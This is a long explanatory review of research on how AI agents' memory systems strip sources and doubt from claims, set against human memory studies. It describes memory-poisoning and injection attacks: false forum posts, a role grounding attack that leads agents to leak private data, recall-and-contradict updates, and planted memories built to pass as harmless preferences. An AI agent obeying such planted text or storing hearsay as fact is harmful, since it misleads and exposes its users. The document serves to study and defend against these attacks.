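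Warning labels on news stories also give readers a reason for doubt, often after they have seen the story. *Nevertheless, partisanship persisted*, a study of such warnings, found that they helped only briefly.

An agent can lose the source of a claim within minutes of reading a page, rather than over weeks, because the memory writer can save the claim without its source in a single step. The loss is also more complete. More than half of the doubtful students at Yale could still name the source when asked, but a source that was never saved cannot be recovered from the agent's memory store.

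### From a stranger's guess to a stored fact

Suppose that the false report about the airline comes from a comment on a travel forum. It could turn into a confident memory in three steps:

1. The assistant reads the forum page in March. A commenter has heard that the airline may have stopped flying. At this point the model can see that the claim comes from a stranger and that the stranger is unsure.
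2. The memory writer turns the page into short facts that make sense by themselves. It can drop the commenter, the "may", or both, and still have a complete sentence.
3. In June, the retrieval step puts the note in front of the model as a flat statement, in the same format as the user's seat preferences.

In *Manufactured Confidence*, Kwon (2026) separately tested how memory systems rewrite claims and how agents later use them, in a setting where errors are easy to count. An agent controls access to a company's files. A fictional employee is only allowed to view them, but a message wrongly states that the employee has become an administrator. Kwon sent the message to two products that condense conversations into facts, Mem0 and LangMem, and to a simple store that keeps each message word for word.

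Mem0 and LangMem turned every injected message into a confident statement with no source, while the word-for-word store never did. The rewriting could also add precision. Mem0 turned a rambling message that mentioned a promotion "last Friday" into a note dating the promotion to around June 19, 2026, which makes it look like a personnel record.

The contrast is less impressive than it sounds, partly because the word-for-word store was bound to score zero. It attaches a speaker label to every message, and Kwon counted a note as lacking a source only if it had neither a speaker label nor a word such as "said" or "noted". The injected messages also expressed little doubt. Kwon describes them as hedged, but they were casual remarks that stated the promotion as a fact. This part of the study therefore shows that rewriting removes a remark's source and offhand tone, but not that it removes words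 of doubt such as "probably".

Two smaller tests used real hedges. In one, Kwon gave a third product, Zep, claims about 12 employees in several wordings. Zep never recorded a claim as flat fact when it contained "probably", but it did so for 11 of the 12 claims worded as rumours. When the claim named someone else as its source, Zep dropped that person all 12 times. In the other test, a model extracted facts from hedged hearsay under ordinary instructions, and the access agent then wrongly approved 45% of requests. The rate fell to 10% after Kwon told the extracting model to keep any hedge or attribution. Memory writers thus seem to keep some kinds of doubt better than others, and they seem worst at recording that a claim is hearsay, as the forum comment about the airline is.

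Whether the source is lost also depends on the model behind the memory writer. Kwon ran Mem0 with four models on five versions of the message. Three models removed the source from at least four versions, but GPT-4o mini removed it from only two.

Agents can hold confident false memories without an attacker. In another test, the employee had once been an administrator, and a long conversation mentioned this early on. When the same conversation later mentioned that the company had withdrawn the promotion, Mem0 and LangMem both updated their notes, and the agent made no wrong approvals. When the withdrawal happened outside the conversation, the notes didn't change, and the agent wrongly approved 69% of requests with Mem0 and 75% with LangMem. These figures are rough because there were only 16 requests per product.

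### What agents respond to in a note

To find out which part of a note matters, Kwon put the false claim directly into the agent's prompt in several wordings. The agent could approve a request, deny it, or pass it on if it could not decide. The table shows the share of requests each model wrongly approved.

| Wording of the claim | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-4o mini | Qwen 2.5 72B | Llama 3.1 70B |
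|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat statement | 81% | 81% | 81% | 81% | 81% |
| Flat, with a user named as the source | 81% | 47% | 79% | 81% | 81% |
| Flat, with a fake official record as the source | 81% | 81% | 81% | 81% | 81% |
| "Reportedly" | 81% | 81% | 81% | 81% | 68% |
| "Probably" | 0% | 0% | 40% | 40% | 24% |
| "Rumor has it" | 0% | 0% | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| Recorded but never verified | 0% | 1% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

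An agent that fully believed the claim would wrongly approve 81% of the requests, because the employee could already make some of the others and even an administrator could not make the rest. Every model reached 81% when the claim was stated flatly. Naming a user as the source made a clear difference only for Claude Haiku. Weakening the wording of the claim itself usually reduced wrong approvals sharply.

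The flat statement already scored the maximum, so the fake official record could not do better. The result doesn't show that official-sounding wording is useless to an attacker. It might still help with a model that accepts plain statements less readily.

Kwon also didn't test a flat statement from a source that the model had reason to distrust. "A user" is a neutral source, and the rumour changed the wording as well as the source. Such a test would come closest to the case of the student who reads *Pravda* on submarines. Kwon's conclusion that agents ignore the source therefore holds for neutral and official sources but is untested for disreputable ones.

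The word "reportedly" had almost no effect, so a memory writer that kept it in its note about the airline would have protected the user very little. GPT-4o mini and Llama did not treat the word as a sign of doubt in the reasoning they wrote before any of 19 approvals. Claude Sonnet noted in 18 of 19 approvals that nobody had verified the clearance, but still approved the request.

More capable models may handle this better. Averaged over three kinds of hearsay, the wrong approval rate was 27% to 54% for the five models in the table but 5% for GPT-5.4. The slightly smaller GPT-5.4 mini still had a rate of 41%. Most of the models in the table are old by late-2026 standards, so the exact figures probably don't apply to newer systems.

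Kwon also tested whether the models were simply biased toward approval. When the employee was an administrator but a note stated flatly and falsely that they were a viewer, all three models in the test denied every legitimate request. In a second task, the agent had to approve or reject expenses using a note that overstated the remaining budget. The agent again made the same number of mistakes whether the figure had no source, was attributed to a user or was attributed to a fake official source.

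Retrieval offers no protection either. In the embeddings Mem0 used, a claim containing "probably" was about as close to the same claim without the word as a confident paraphrase was, so a similarity search would return a tentative note about as readily as a confident one.

When Kwon gave three of the models access to a reliable staff directory that listed the true clearance, they decided every case correctly. Labeling the note "unverified" worked less well, reducing wrong approvals from 72% to between 28% and 52%, depending on the model. An instruction to distrust the note stopped wrong approvals altogether, but the agents then passed on every request, even when the note was right.

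All of these were small, invented scenarios, usually with a few dozen requests per model, and the directory was correct by design. Kwon ran the models at a setting that removes almost all randomness, so the percentages describe those scenarios exactly but don't estimate how often such errors occur in real use. An assistant with a false memory about an airline would also usually have other evidence, because it can look up flights, while the access agent had only the note until Kwon added the directory.

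### False claims that an agent picks up in the background

In Kwon's experiments, the false claim arrived in a message to the memory system. An agent can also come across a false claim by itself while its user is away. OpenClaw, the open-source personal agent from Dash and colleagues' benchmark, has a heartbeat feature that wakes it at intervals to check email, news feeds or social platforms. The heartbeat runs in the same session as the user's conversation, so anything the agent reads during it enters the context it later uses to answer the user. If the agent finds nothing urgent, nothing appears in the chat window.

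Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Mind Your HEARTBEAT!*, studied what happens when the agent reads a false post in this way. They built a private copy of Moltbook, a discussion site whose members are mostly AI agents, and planted nine false posts:

- Three recommended a version of a real software package with a known security flaw.
- Three promoted an invented financial service with a hidden weakness over a safer one.
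- Three cited research papers that do not exist.

Five OpenClaw agents read the posts. All ran Claude Haiku 4.5, but each had a different personality: bold, cheerful, curious, wise or skeptical. Afterwards a user asked for advice on the same subject, and another model judged whether the agent's answer followed the false post.

The researchers varied two cues, authority (whether a moderator or an ordinary member wrote the post) and consensus (whether all the comments under it agreed or at least one expressed doubt). The posts misled the agents most when both cues were present. Much of the effect remained when an ordinary member wrote the post, but it fell sharply when the comments included doubt, even if a moderator had written the post.

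With both cues, the bold agent followed the false post in 61% of cases and the skeptical one in 17%. The paper's summary gives the 61% figure, but the average across the five personalities was about 47%. Giving the agents a web search tool hardly changed these rates, in part because they did not always use it.

Consensus may look stronger than authority partly because the researchers removed consensus by using a comment that expressed doubt. Such a comment gives the agent a reason to be careful, while a post by an ordinary member merely lacks a moderator's backing. Testing a post with no comments would have separated the effect of agreement from the effect of an objection. The result still matters in practice because it is much easier for an attacker to open several accounts and have them agree with one another than to become a moderator.

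In the next experiment, both cues were always present. After the agent had read the post and done some unrelated work, the user asked it to save its memories. The request ranged from a passing hint to an explicit request to review the whole session. The researchers then started a new session and asked for advice. They repeated the procedure with the false post hidden among 19 harmless ones. The table gives the results without web search.

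| User's request to save | Saved, false post alone | Misled later, false post alone | Saved, 1 post in 20 | Misled later, 1 post in 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Casual hint | 26.7% | 17.8% | 8.9% | 4.4% |
| Polite request | 40.0% | 24.4% | 17.8% | 11.1% |
| Instruction to save everything important | 64.4% | 42.2% | 13.3% | 6.7% |
| Request to review the session and save useful findings | 91.1% | 75.6% | 28.9% | 17.8% |

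When the user explicitly asked the agent to go through the session and save what was useful, it saved up to 91% of the false claims and acted on up to 76% of them in a later session. Without a request, it saved none. The request also has to come while the false post is still in context. When the false post was among 20 posts, the same request led the agent to save 29% of the false claims and act on 18%. Web search helped more in the new session than in the old one, cutting the share of false claims the agent acted on from 76% to 42%.

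The posts contained no hidden instruction and didn't need one, because the user told the agent to save information and the agent chose what to save. The false post was among the things the agent had read, although the user had never seen it.

The agent saved 40% of the false claims in each of the three subject areas when given the polite request. When the user asked it to save everything important, it saved 87% of the claims about financial services, 73% of the invented papers and only 33% of the software advice. This suggests, though only weakly, that the model's judgement of importance depends on what a claim is about as well as on how it sounds, because the posts differed in more than their subject.

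Zhang, Zhao and colleagues compare their results to source monitoring errors and the sleeper effect, and argue that a forum post becomes the agent's "own knowledge" once the source is gone. Their figures show whether the agent saved a claim and whether it later acted on it, but not how many saved notes still mentioned the forum. The saving experiments also used only posts on which everyone agreed. A closer parallel to the sleeper effect would add a doubting comment under the post and check whether the agent saved the claim without the doubt.

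The results apply to the OpenClaw version of January 24, 2026. In February, a developer proposed a change that would remove uneventful heartbeat checks from the session's record. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues consider this a partial remedy because the heartbeat would still share a session with the user.

### When memory credits a stranger's words to the user

A memory system can also replace the true source with a false one. *Is it my preference?* (Bu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes a "role grounding attack". An agent on a social platform posts about a useful tool and quotes a conversation in which its user says they prefer it. Another agent reads the post and stores the preference as its own user's.

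The confusion comes from the word "user". In the quoted conversation it means the stranger, but in a memory system it normally means the person the agent serves. The post doesn't misstate who wrote it, and in the experiments every post kept a label naming its publisher.

The researchers examined how three memory systems stored 125 such posts. Mem0 recorded the stranger's preference as the user's own, with no mention of the stranger, in 78% of the resulting notes, compared with 76% for A-MEM and 99% for Hindsight. To check whether the systems had identified the source correctly but left it out, the researchers had them label each note as belonging to their own user or to someone else. Mem0 assigned 92% of the notes to its own user and the other two assigned all of them, so the systems had evidently misidentified the source.

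In a larger test with five memory systems and six models, agents then had to choose a tool for an ordinary task, usually from ten candidates. They picked the attacker's tool 92% of the time on average. In a harsher version, the quoted user also preferred more accurate results, and the attacker claimed in the tool's description that supplying private data would improve accuracy. The agents supplied the data in 70% of cases.

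The original attack on Mem0 depended on the quoted conversation. When the researchers removed it, or had the agent state the preference as its own, Mem0 attributed more than 90% of the notes to the correct source. The attack also worked, to varying degrees, with other formats that attribute a preference to the agent's owner, such as a task brief. When a reminder before each memory update explained whom the quoted "user" referred to, the attack's success rate fell by 62 percentage points on average, which supports the explanation.

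These results seem to conflict with Kwon's, because here the source mattered a great deal. When a note correctly credited the preference to the stranger, agents chose the attacker's tool in only about 9% of cases, roughly the rate expected from choosing at random among ten tools. They chose it in more than 90% of cases when the note credited the preference to the user. The results probably differ because the claims were of different kinds. A report that an airline has collapsed matters to every traveller, even if it comes from a stranger, and removing the source takes away a reason to doubt it. But a stranger's preference for window seats has no bearing on which seat the user wants, so removing the source makes an irrelevant statement seem relevant.

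Some of A-MEM's notes mentioned the stranger but still presented the preference as the user's, and agents acted on these notes 90% of the time.

### Certainty, consensus and drama

Flat wording and visible agreement both make a claim stand out as something to act on. There is weaker evidence that they also make an agent more likely to save it. Kwon's wording test did not involve storage, and Zhang, Zhao and colleagues varied consensus only within a single session. The closest evidence comes from Dash and colleagues, who found that repeated claims entered memory more often than claims made once. This is relevant because several agreeing comments are a kind of repetition.

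None of these experiments varied emotional charge. False claims about access rights, software versions and weather tools succeeded without distressing content, so an attacker evidently does not need such content to make a false claim persist after its source is lost. Emotional content might still make the problem worse, because a frightening claim could keep influencing the agent after the record of its doubtful origin is gone. This is a hypothesis with at least two possible mechanisms.

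Dramatic content can keep influencing an agent after its source is lost, through the wording of the stored note or through an importance score. If a forum comment describes families stranded when an airline collapsed, the memory writer might drop the anonymous commenter but keep the stranded families, since they seem to be part of the event. The model would then read an alarming account with no sign that it came from an anonymous comment. If the system gave the page a high importance score before condensing it, it could keep retrieving the note because of that score, even after both the dramatic details and the reason for doubt were gone from the text.

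The human findings are compatible with this but don't settle it. The sleeper effect is larger for messages that make a strong initial impression, though in those studies the impression came mostly from arguments rather than emotion. An agent could also behave in the opposite way. A model might treat a frightening rumour carefully and record exactly who reported it, or a memory writer that keeps entries short might drop the dramatic details along with the source.

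A test could again compare calm, distressing, and urgent but unemotional versions of the claim, this time with the same degree of doubt in each. Each version would appear once from an anonymous commenter and once from a reputable newspaper. Researchers could check which notes kept the source, the doubt and the alarming details, and then measure how often each note changed the assistant's advice. If the hypothesis is right, the anonymous commenter's distressing version should change the advice more often than the same commenter's calm one, even among notes that omit the source.

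## What happens to an old memory when it is recalled and rewritten

An attacker planting a false claim may have to change or outweigh a correct memory the agent already has, such as a travel assistant's note that an airline flies to Lisbon. Research on animals and people suggests a way to do this. Some psychologists think that recalling a memory makes it unstable for a few hours, and that it may be open to change until the brain stabilises it again, a process they call reconsolidation. An attacker could try something similar by getting an agent to recall a true memory and then contradicting it. However, the human evidence is disputed, and an agent's memory changes for different reasons.

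### Fear memories in rats

On the standard account, a memory stays stable once consolidation is over. Nader, Schafe and LeDoux (2000), in *Fear memories require protein synthesis in the amygdala for reconsolidation after retrieval*, found that a stable memory can become fragile again. Their experiment ran over several days:

1. The researchers played rats a tone and gave them a foot shock, until the rats froze at the tone alone.
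2. A day later, some of the rats heard the tone again without a shock. They froze, so they evidently remembered it. The researchers then injected anisomycin, a drug that stops cells from making new proteins, into the amygdala.
3. On the following day, the researchers played the tone once more and measured how much the rats froze.

Rats that had heard the tone as a reminder just before the injection froze much less afterward. The drug did not impair the memory in rats that had no reminder, or in rats injected six hours after the reminder. It worked on both one-day-old and 14-day-old memories.

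The researchers concluded that recall had made the memory unstable and that the brain needed new proteins to stabilise it. Rats still remembered the tone about four hours after the treatment and lost the memory only later, which fits the idea that the drug blocked a slow repair process rather than simply erasing the memory. *Molecular Mechanisms of Reconsolidation-Dependent Memory Updating* calls the experiment a rediscovery, because researchers had found a similar effect in 1968 and then largely forgotten it.

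The rats only lost a memory. An attacker who wants an agent to believe something untrue has to create a false one, so the experiments on people are a closer match.

### A blue basket and two lists of objects

Researchers cannot inject anisomycin into people's brains, so most human studies try to disturb a recalled memory by teaching the person something new. Hupbach, Gomez and colleagues (2007), in *Reconsolidation of episodic memories*, did this with household objects. On a Monday, an experimenter took 20 objects, such as a balloon, a feather and a tennis ball, out of a bag and put them one by one into a blue basket while a student memorised them.

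On Wednesday, the experimenter showed 12 of the students the empty basket and asked whether they remembered what they had done with it. The experimenter stopped anyone who started to name objects, so that the question reminded them of the session but not the list. These students then learned 20 new objects. Another 12 students learned the new objects in a different room from a different experimenter, who did not mention Monday. On Friday, everyone tried to recall Monday's objects.

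The students who had seen the basket remembered as many of Monday's objects as the others did, but they also named many of Wednesday's objects as if they had been in the basket. Students without the reminder seldom made this mistake. When the researchers repeated the experiment but tested people straight after the second list, almost nobody made the mistake, with or without a reminder. The theory predicts this delay, because the altered memory needs time to stabilise. The reminder did not affect memory for the second list, so the mixing went only one way.

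In 2013, Jason Chan and Jessica LaPaglia reported impairing people's memory of a specific event by misleading them about it after they recalled it. BrainFacts' *Changing Your Mind* notes that they used no drugs or electric shocks, and quotes Chan as saying that some scientists who heard the results "didn't believe" them.

Other experiments also found that recall and new learning have to occur together to alter an old memory. In *Post-retrieval Distortions of Self-Referential Negative Memory*, people falsely recalled more after remembering the original material and then learning something new than after doing only one of these. Schwabe and Wolf (2009), in *New Episodic Learning Interferes with the Reconsolidation of Autobiographical Memories*, had people recall events from their own lives and then memorise a story. A week later, their memory was impaired for the neutral events but not for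 the emotional ones. If that result is general, emotion in an old memory protects it. The result doesn't show what happens when the new information is emotional, as an attacker's would be.

### The replication dispute

Hupbach and colleagues cited an experiment by Walker and colleagues (2003) as evidence that human memories reconsolidate. People learned to tap a short sequence on a keyboard. The next day, they practised it briefly and immediately learned a second sequence. On the third day, their accuracy on the original sequence had dropped by about 57%.

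In *Postretrieval new learning does not reliably induce human memory updating via reconsolidation*, Hardwicke, Taqi and Shanks (2016) repeated this experiment four times, once with the original team's software. The original result came from 16 people. Across 64 new participants, accuracy dropped by less than 1%.

They then ran three experiments in which 48 people had to consciously recall sequences resembling phone numbers or passwords. Those who had recalled the old sequence before learning a new one scored 0.64 on the final test, where 1 is perfect, and those who had not scored 0.49. The difference was not statistically significant, but it was in the opposite direction from what the theory predicts. Recalling something is also practice, which may protect the memory.

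These failures are direct evidence against the tapping experiment but only indirect evidence against the work of Hupbach or of Chan and LaPaglia, because Hardwicke and colleagues did not repeat those experiments. *Intrusions in episodic memory* (2017) directly tested Hupbach's method. The first attempt to replicate the mixing of the lists ran into difficulty. A second attempt, in a very unusual and memorable room, succeeded, but the effect was small. A third experiment found no support for the assumption that returning to the room reactivates the old list and makes it unstable.

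That study favors a simpler explanation, that people link objects to the setting where they learned them. Hupbach's reminded students met the same experimenter on both days, so thinking back to Monday's session could also bring Wednesday's objects to mind without any change to the old memory. *Mechanisms of Memory Updating* (Kiley and Parks, 2022) similarly found that new material mixed with old only when people were in the same mood at every session. This suggests that the match between sessions matters, not just recall.

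Hupbach's group tried to settle part of this in *Episodic memory reconsolidation* by asking people where each object came from. Those who had received a reminder gave the wrong source for objects from the second set, while the rest made very few such errors. This rules out the possibility that the reminded participants were just naming every object they could think of, but it is less clear whether it rules out confusion between two intact memories.

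In *Parameters of Memory Reconsolidation*, new material that people memorised deliberately mixed with the old memory only after a reminder, while material they picked up incidentally seemed to mix with it whether or not they were reminded.

Elsey, Van Ast and Kindt (2018), in *Human memory reconsolidation*, reviewed the field and proposed four signs to look for:

- Recall and the later intervention have an effect together that neither has alone, and that is larger than the sum of their separate effects.
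- The intervention stops working after a few hours.
- Only the recalled memory changes.
- The change appears on a later test but not immediately.

Even a study that finds all four does not prove that reconsolidation happened, because other processes could produce the same behaviour. Elsey and colleagues call reconsolidation "viable but hotly contested". The 2021 review *Is Reconsolidation a General Property of Memory?* considers the evidence fairly consistent for learned fear responses and controversial for memories that people can consciously describe. Even for fear, Elsey and colleagues list several experiments that tried to weaken it after a reminder and failed.

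### Surprise as a condition for updating

One possible explanation for the conflicting results is that recall makes a memory unstable only if there is also a prediction error, a mismatch between what a person expects and what happens. If a reminder unfolds exactly as before, there would be nothing to update. *Differential Left Hippocampal Activation during Retrieval with Different Types of Reminders* reports that unpredictable reminders started the process most effectively.

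Elsey and colleagues describe an experiment on heavy drinkers who expected to drink a beer and were then told not to. The researchers next paired alcohol with disgusting images and very bitter liquids. This weakened the pull of alcohol-related pictures more in these drinkers than in people who had the disgust treatment without the surprise, but the groups did not differ in how much they later drank.

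Hardwicke and colleagues doubt this explanation. If a lack of surprise made their own experiments fail, the original tapping experiment should have failed too, because its participants practised the whole sequence as expected. They also cite studies that found an effect without a prediction error and others that found no effect despite one. Surprise may therefore be neither necessary nor sufficient for the effect.

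Surprise also differs from emotional charge. A cancelled beer is surprising but hardly distressing, and someone who has read many reports of airline failures may still be upset by the next one without being surprised.

### Add, update, delete or leave alone

In an agent, software decides explicitly what happens to an old memory. Ding and Wu (2026), in *Probing Stability-Plasticity Tradeoffs in Agent Memory through Cognitive Experimental Paradigms*, list four operations that some memory systems use: add, update, delete and no change. A typical update works like this:

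1. The memory writer extracts a candidate fact from the new text.
2. The system searches the store for entries with a similar meaning.
3. A language model compares the candidate with those entries and picks an operation.
4. Ordinary code carries out the operation.

Some systems mark an outdated fact as no longer valid instead of deleting it. Others store everything and rely on the model that answers the user to resolve any conflicts.

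An attacker can exploit such a system by getting the agent to recall a true memory, then supplying a striking contradiction while the record is open to revision. One piece of text can do both under the procedure above, because the search in step 2 uses the candidate fact as its query. A false claim about an airline's Lisbon flights retrieves the true note about those flights, even if the attacker does not know the note exists.

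Suppose the travel assistant reads the airline's timetable in February and stores a note that the airline flies to Lisbon daily, with the timetable as its source. In May, the user asks for a summary of a page about Lisbon that falsely says the airline has dropped the route. The memory writer extracts that claim, and the search finds the February note. The outcome depends on which operation the model picks.

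| Operation | What the store holds afterwards | What the assistant can retrieve in June |
|---|---|---|
| No change | The true note | The true note |
| Add | Both notes | Both, or only the one closer to the question |
| Mark the old note as outdated, then add | The false claim as current and the true one as history | The false claim, with the older note still recoverable |
| Update | The false claim in place of the true one | Only the false claim |
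| Delete, then add | Only the false claim, as a new entry | Only the false claim |

Updating a note can do more harm than deleting it. If the model merges the new claim into the old note and keeps the rest, the note could list the airline's timetable as the source for the false claim that the airline no longer flies to Lisbon. The claim would then seem more reliable than if it were attributed to the page it came from.

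The same operation would be right if the airline really had dropped the route. A system that never revised its notes would be immune to this attack, but it would also keep telling its user that cancelled flights were running. The model has to judge whether the new text is good enough evidence, and salience could affect that judgment. An account of passengers stranded in Lisbon, an official-looking notice or the fact that the user holds a ticket might each make the model more likely to update the note, though a shocking claim could also make it more suspicious.

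### A file has no unstable period

Liang and colleagues compare the updating of agent memories to the "plasticity window" that recall opens in the brain. The two processes are similar in that recall is often a precondition for change, since an agent has to find or read an old entry before it can revise it. A mismatch is often needed too, because the model has nothing to correct when new text agrees with the old note. In both cases, new material can also end up inside an old memory with the wrong source attached.

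But retrieving a file does not destabilise it. The text stays the same until code writes to it, whether a second or a year later, so an attacker has no six-hour deadline. If an agent's update fails before it writes anything, the old note remains, whereas the rats lost their fear when a drug stopped the memory from restabilising. A rewritten note also takes effect at once, while the students in Hupbach's study showed no change until a later day.

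Recall could even protect an agent's memory. If the system retrieves the true note before the model reads the false page, the model can detect the contradiction, whereas without the note it may simply add the false claim. The effect of recall on an agent's memory is therefore an open question, and researchers would have to test it separately from the effect of the contradiction.

### MEMPROBE's 56 episodes

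Ding and Wu came closest to such a test in September 2026 with MEMPROBE, a set of 56 invented histories, which they call episodes. Each one establishes a fact, such as who owns a project or which port a server uses, and surrounds it with unrelated conversation. It then introduces new information and ends with questions. There are 1,246 sessions and 224 questions in all. The episodes follow four patterns from research on human memory, with 14 episodes each:

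- **Interference.** A genuine update competes with similar facts that should not change the memory.
- **Misinformation.** Later information conflicts with the original fact, as in Loftus's experiments, and the system has to consider its source. It should accept a user's correction but not a rumour or an outdated tool result.
- **Consolidation strength.** Some facts come up once and others repeatedly. A weak challenge should not overturn a well-supported fact.
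- **Reconsolidation window.** Something brings up the old memory before new evidence arrives. The system should revise it for reliable evidence but not for speculation.

In about half of the episodes the system should accept an update, and in the rest it should keep what it has. This gives two measures:

plasticity = correct answers ÷ all questions, in episodes that call for an update

stability = correct answers ÷ all questions, in episodes that call for keeping the old memory

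Ding and Wu tested six memory systems. They fed each one the sessions in order, then had the same model, Gemini 3 Flash, answer the questions from what the system retrieved. For comparison, the model also answered from the full history. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. Source fidelity covers questions about where a value came from and whether a conflicting value was valid.

| System | Plasticity | Stability | Misinformation | Reconsolidation | Source fidelity |
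|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 91.1 | 85.7 | 85.7 | 89.3 | 64.5 |
| Cognee | 75.0 | 88.4 | 80.4 | 80.4 | 64.5 |
| LangMem | 63.4 | 67.0 | 66.1 | 64.3 | 46.8 |
| Graphiti | 58.9 | 66.1 | 60.7 | 60.7 | 41.9 |
| MemoryOS | 54.5 | 66.1 | 55.4 | 62.5 | 33.9 |
| Mem0 | 28.6 | 54.5 | 46.4 | 44.6 | 17.7 |
| Full history | not reported | not reported | 91.1 | 91.1 | 66.1 |

The stability questions also cover sources, earlier values and the order of events, so a system can keep the right fact and still lose points for not retaining its source. Mem0's stability of 54.5% therefore does not mean that it accepted false information the other 45.5% of the time, and none of these figures measures how often an attack succeeds.

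LangMem and Graphiti had statistically indistinguishable overall scores but failed in different ways. Graphiti correctly reported a fact's previous value 96.4% of the time, compared with 67.9% for LangMem. LangMem did better on current values, at 80.4% against 66.1%. In the Lisbon example, a system like Graphiti would be more likely to still have the true note after accepting the false one.

Even a model that had the full history scored only 66.1% on identifying sources. A-MEM and Cognee nearly matched that, so they had kept most of what the model could use. Ding and Wu checked the errors by hand and found the source missing from the retrieved memory in 20 of Mem0's 27 errors but only 2 of A-MEM's 8. However, no attacker was trying to confuse the system in this test, and A-MEM was among the systems that credited a stranger's preferences to the user in Bu and colleagues' role grounding attack.

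### Whether MEMPROBE isolates recall

The reconsolidation score does not isolate the effect of recall on a memory. Ding and Wu recorded whether each episode brought up the old memory first, but they did not report a comparison between otherwise identical episodes with and without that step. Elsey and colleagues' standard for human studies requires that comparison, ideally both with and without the new information.

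Comparing the reconsolidation and misinformation scores is no substitute, because the episodes differ in other ways. The gaps are also small. Mem0's scores of 44.6% and 46.4% differ by one question out of 56, and A-MEM's scores of 89.3% and 85.7% differ by two. Across the six systems, scores on any two patterns correlated at 0.85 or higher, and Ding and Wu accept that these scores largely reflect general competence.

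They also built a second set of 40 episodes with different kinds of facts and had GPT-5.6 answer the questions. On this set, Mem0 did better on reconsolidation than on misinformation (48.6% against 34.2%), while LangMem did worse (63.2% against 70.3%). These results don't show a consistent effect of recall on agents.

MEMPROBE varies how reliable and how well supported a claim is, which are good reasons to update or not, but it does not vary emotion either. A researcher could adapt it by running each episode with and without a question that makes the agent recall the old note, then presenting the same contradiction in calm, distressing or official-sounding words. The question should make little difference for systems that search for related notes at every update, because the search recalls the old note anyway. It might matter more for an agent that edits its own files and has to decide to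 look at the old note first.

### Damage without an attacker

A memory can also get worse through routine rewriting. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, studied agents that turn past tasks into general lessons and keep revising them. In the clearest test, GPT-5.4 began with 19 visual puzzles that it could solve every time without any memory. The researchers then gave it the correct solutions one puzzle at a time and had it update its written lessons after each. After repeated rounds, it solved only about 54% of the same puzzles. (The paper's abstract gives 54% as the failure rate, but the results show that it is the success rate.)

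The lessons came from correct solutions, so bad information cannot explain the drop. When the model instead wrote its lessons from all 19 solutions together, it still solved every puzzle, even after 50 rounds of refreshing the lessons. The drop seems to come from piecemeal updates, in which each new version builds on the mistakes of the last.

In a broader test on 33 puzzles, average accuracy over ten runs was 58.5% without memory and 38.5% after ten rounds of memory updates. The researchers also let four newer models inspect, revise and delete their own memories over 400 steps. All four improved at first and then declined. GPT-5.5 rose from 78% without memory to a peak of 80%, then fell to 68%. DeepSeek V4 Pro rose from 28% to 40%, then fell to 18%. Claude Sonnet 5 fell from its peak to 48%, which was still above its 40% without memory.

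One cause was that the models removed the conditions under which a lesson applied, much as memory writers drop a word like "reportedly" from a claim. A rule that worked for one kind of puzzle then interfered with others. The models also grouped unrelated puzzles and drew overly narrow lessons from repetitive ones.

These were lessons about how to solve tasks, so the figures do not apply to factual notes, such as one about an airline. Rewriting might also damage a planted belief as easily as a true one. But if a true note lost its date and source over several rewrites, the model would have less reason to prefer it when something contradicted it.

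### Plausible errors and obvious ones

In *Can an LLM dream?* (November 2026), Zou tested how mistakes in the source material affect a rewritten memory. An agent running Claude Opus 5.5 went through ten simulated days of conversation and revised its memory each night from the day's transcript. Zou wanted to know whether distorting the transcript would help the agent generalise, as one theory says dreams do for people. Neither of the two kinds of distortion helped, but their effects were very different.

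In one version, Zou altered 40% of the messages by inserting plausible but wrong details or swapping in messages from an earlier day. The agent's final score on questions about the conversations fell from 76% to 60%. In the other, Zou either replaced 40% of the messages with passages from *Moby-Dick* or inserted words from the novel throughout them, and the score stayed at 76%.

The agent had recognised the intrusions from the novel. Its instructions never mentioned corruption, but in one run that Zou examined, its memory contained 112 notes marking material as corrupted and no text from *Moby-Dick*. The corresponding run with plausible errors had one such note.

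Plausible errors misled the agent even when it had also seen the correct information. Zou looked at questions whose answers appeared in several messages, where the distortion had altered some of those messages but left at least one intact. With plausible errors, the agent answered 40% of 67 such questions correctly, compared with 75% when nothing was distorted. With text from the novel, it answered 79% of 57 questions correctly.

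Zou altered the transcript before the nightly rewrite and left the stored notes alone, so the experiment did not test the recall-and-contradict attack. It also involved only one model, three conversation histories and no attacker. Still, the results give reason to doubt that a contradiction has to be striking to work, since the small errors that stood out least were stored in memory as facts, while the most noticeable text did no damage.

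A passage about whaling stands out in an unrelated conversation, whereas a distressing report about a cancelled route fits easily into a page about travel. Zou's results distinguish plausible distortions from out-of-place ones, but they can't be used to compare calm distortions with emotional ones because none was designed to be upsetting.

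## How a planted memory returns, steers the agent and resists correction

A false note in a memory store has no effect until the agent retrieves it in a later session and acts on it. This can keep happening until someone removes or corrects the note.

### Related and unrelated requests

To see what happens after storage, Pulipaka and colleagues put 400 false memories into stores that also held ordinary ones, then started new sessions without the hostile document. They tested the 200 false memories about the user in conversations of three to six turns, and each of the 200 about agent actions with a task in a simulated version of OpenClaw. For each kind, half of the requests were related to the false memory. A separate language model chose which memories to retrieve.

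In conversations, the retrieval step returned the false memory for 90% to 95% of related requests, depending on the model, but for 3% to 8% of unrelated ones. Once the memory was in context, it changed the model's behaviour in 42% to 85% of related conversations and in 0% to 6% of unrelated ones. The table gives the figures for related requests.

| Model | Conversations, retrieved | Conversations, used | Agent tasks, retrieved | Agent tasks, used |
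|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 94% | 42% | 98% | 83% |
| GPT-5.5 | 92% | 54% | 96% | 79% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 91% | 69% | 94% | 60% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90% | 83% | 95% | 89% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 91% | 78% | 95% | 82% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 95% | 85% | 95% | 80% |

On unrelated agent tasks, retrieval was somewhat higher than in conversations, at 13% to 18%, and use ranged from 6% to 17%.

Pulipaka and colleagues think false memories work best when they resemble useful context, such as a preference or a workflow requirement. The model can follow the memory and still appear to do what the user asked. For example, a travel assistant that leaves one airline out of its suggestions still produces a sensible list of flights, so the user has no obvious reason to ask what is missing.

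### Multiplying the rates

GPT-5.4 saved 99.4% of the false preferences when it used its own memory tool. Multiplying that by its retrieval and usage rates for related conversations gives a rough chance that the whole attack works:

0.994 × 0.94 × 0.42 ≈ 0.39

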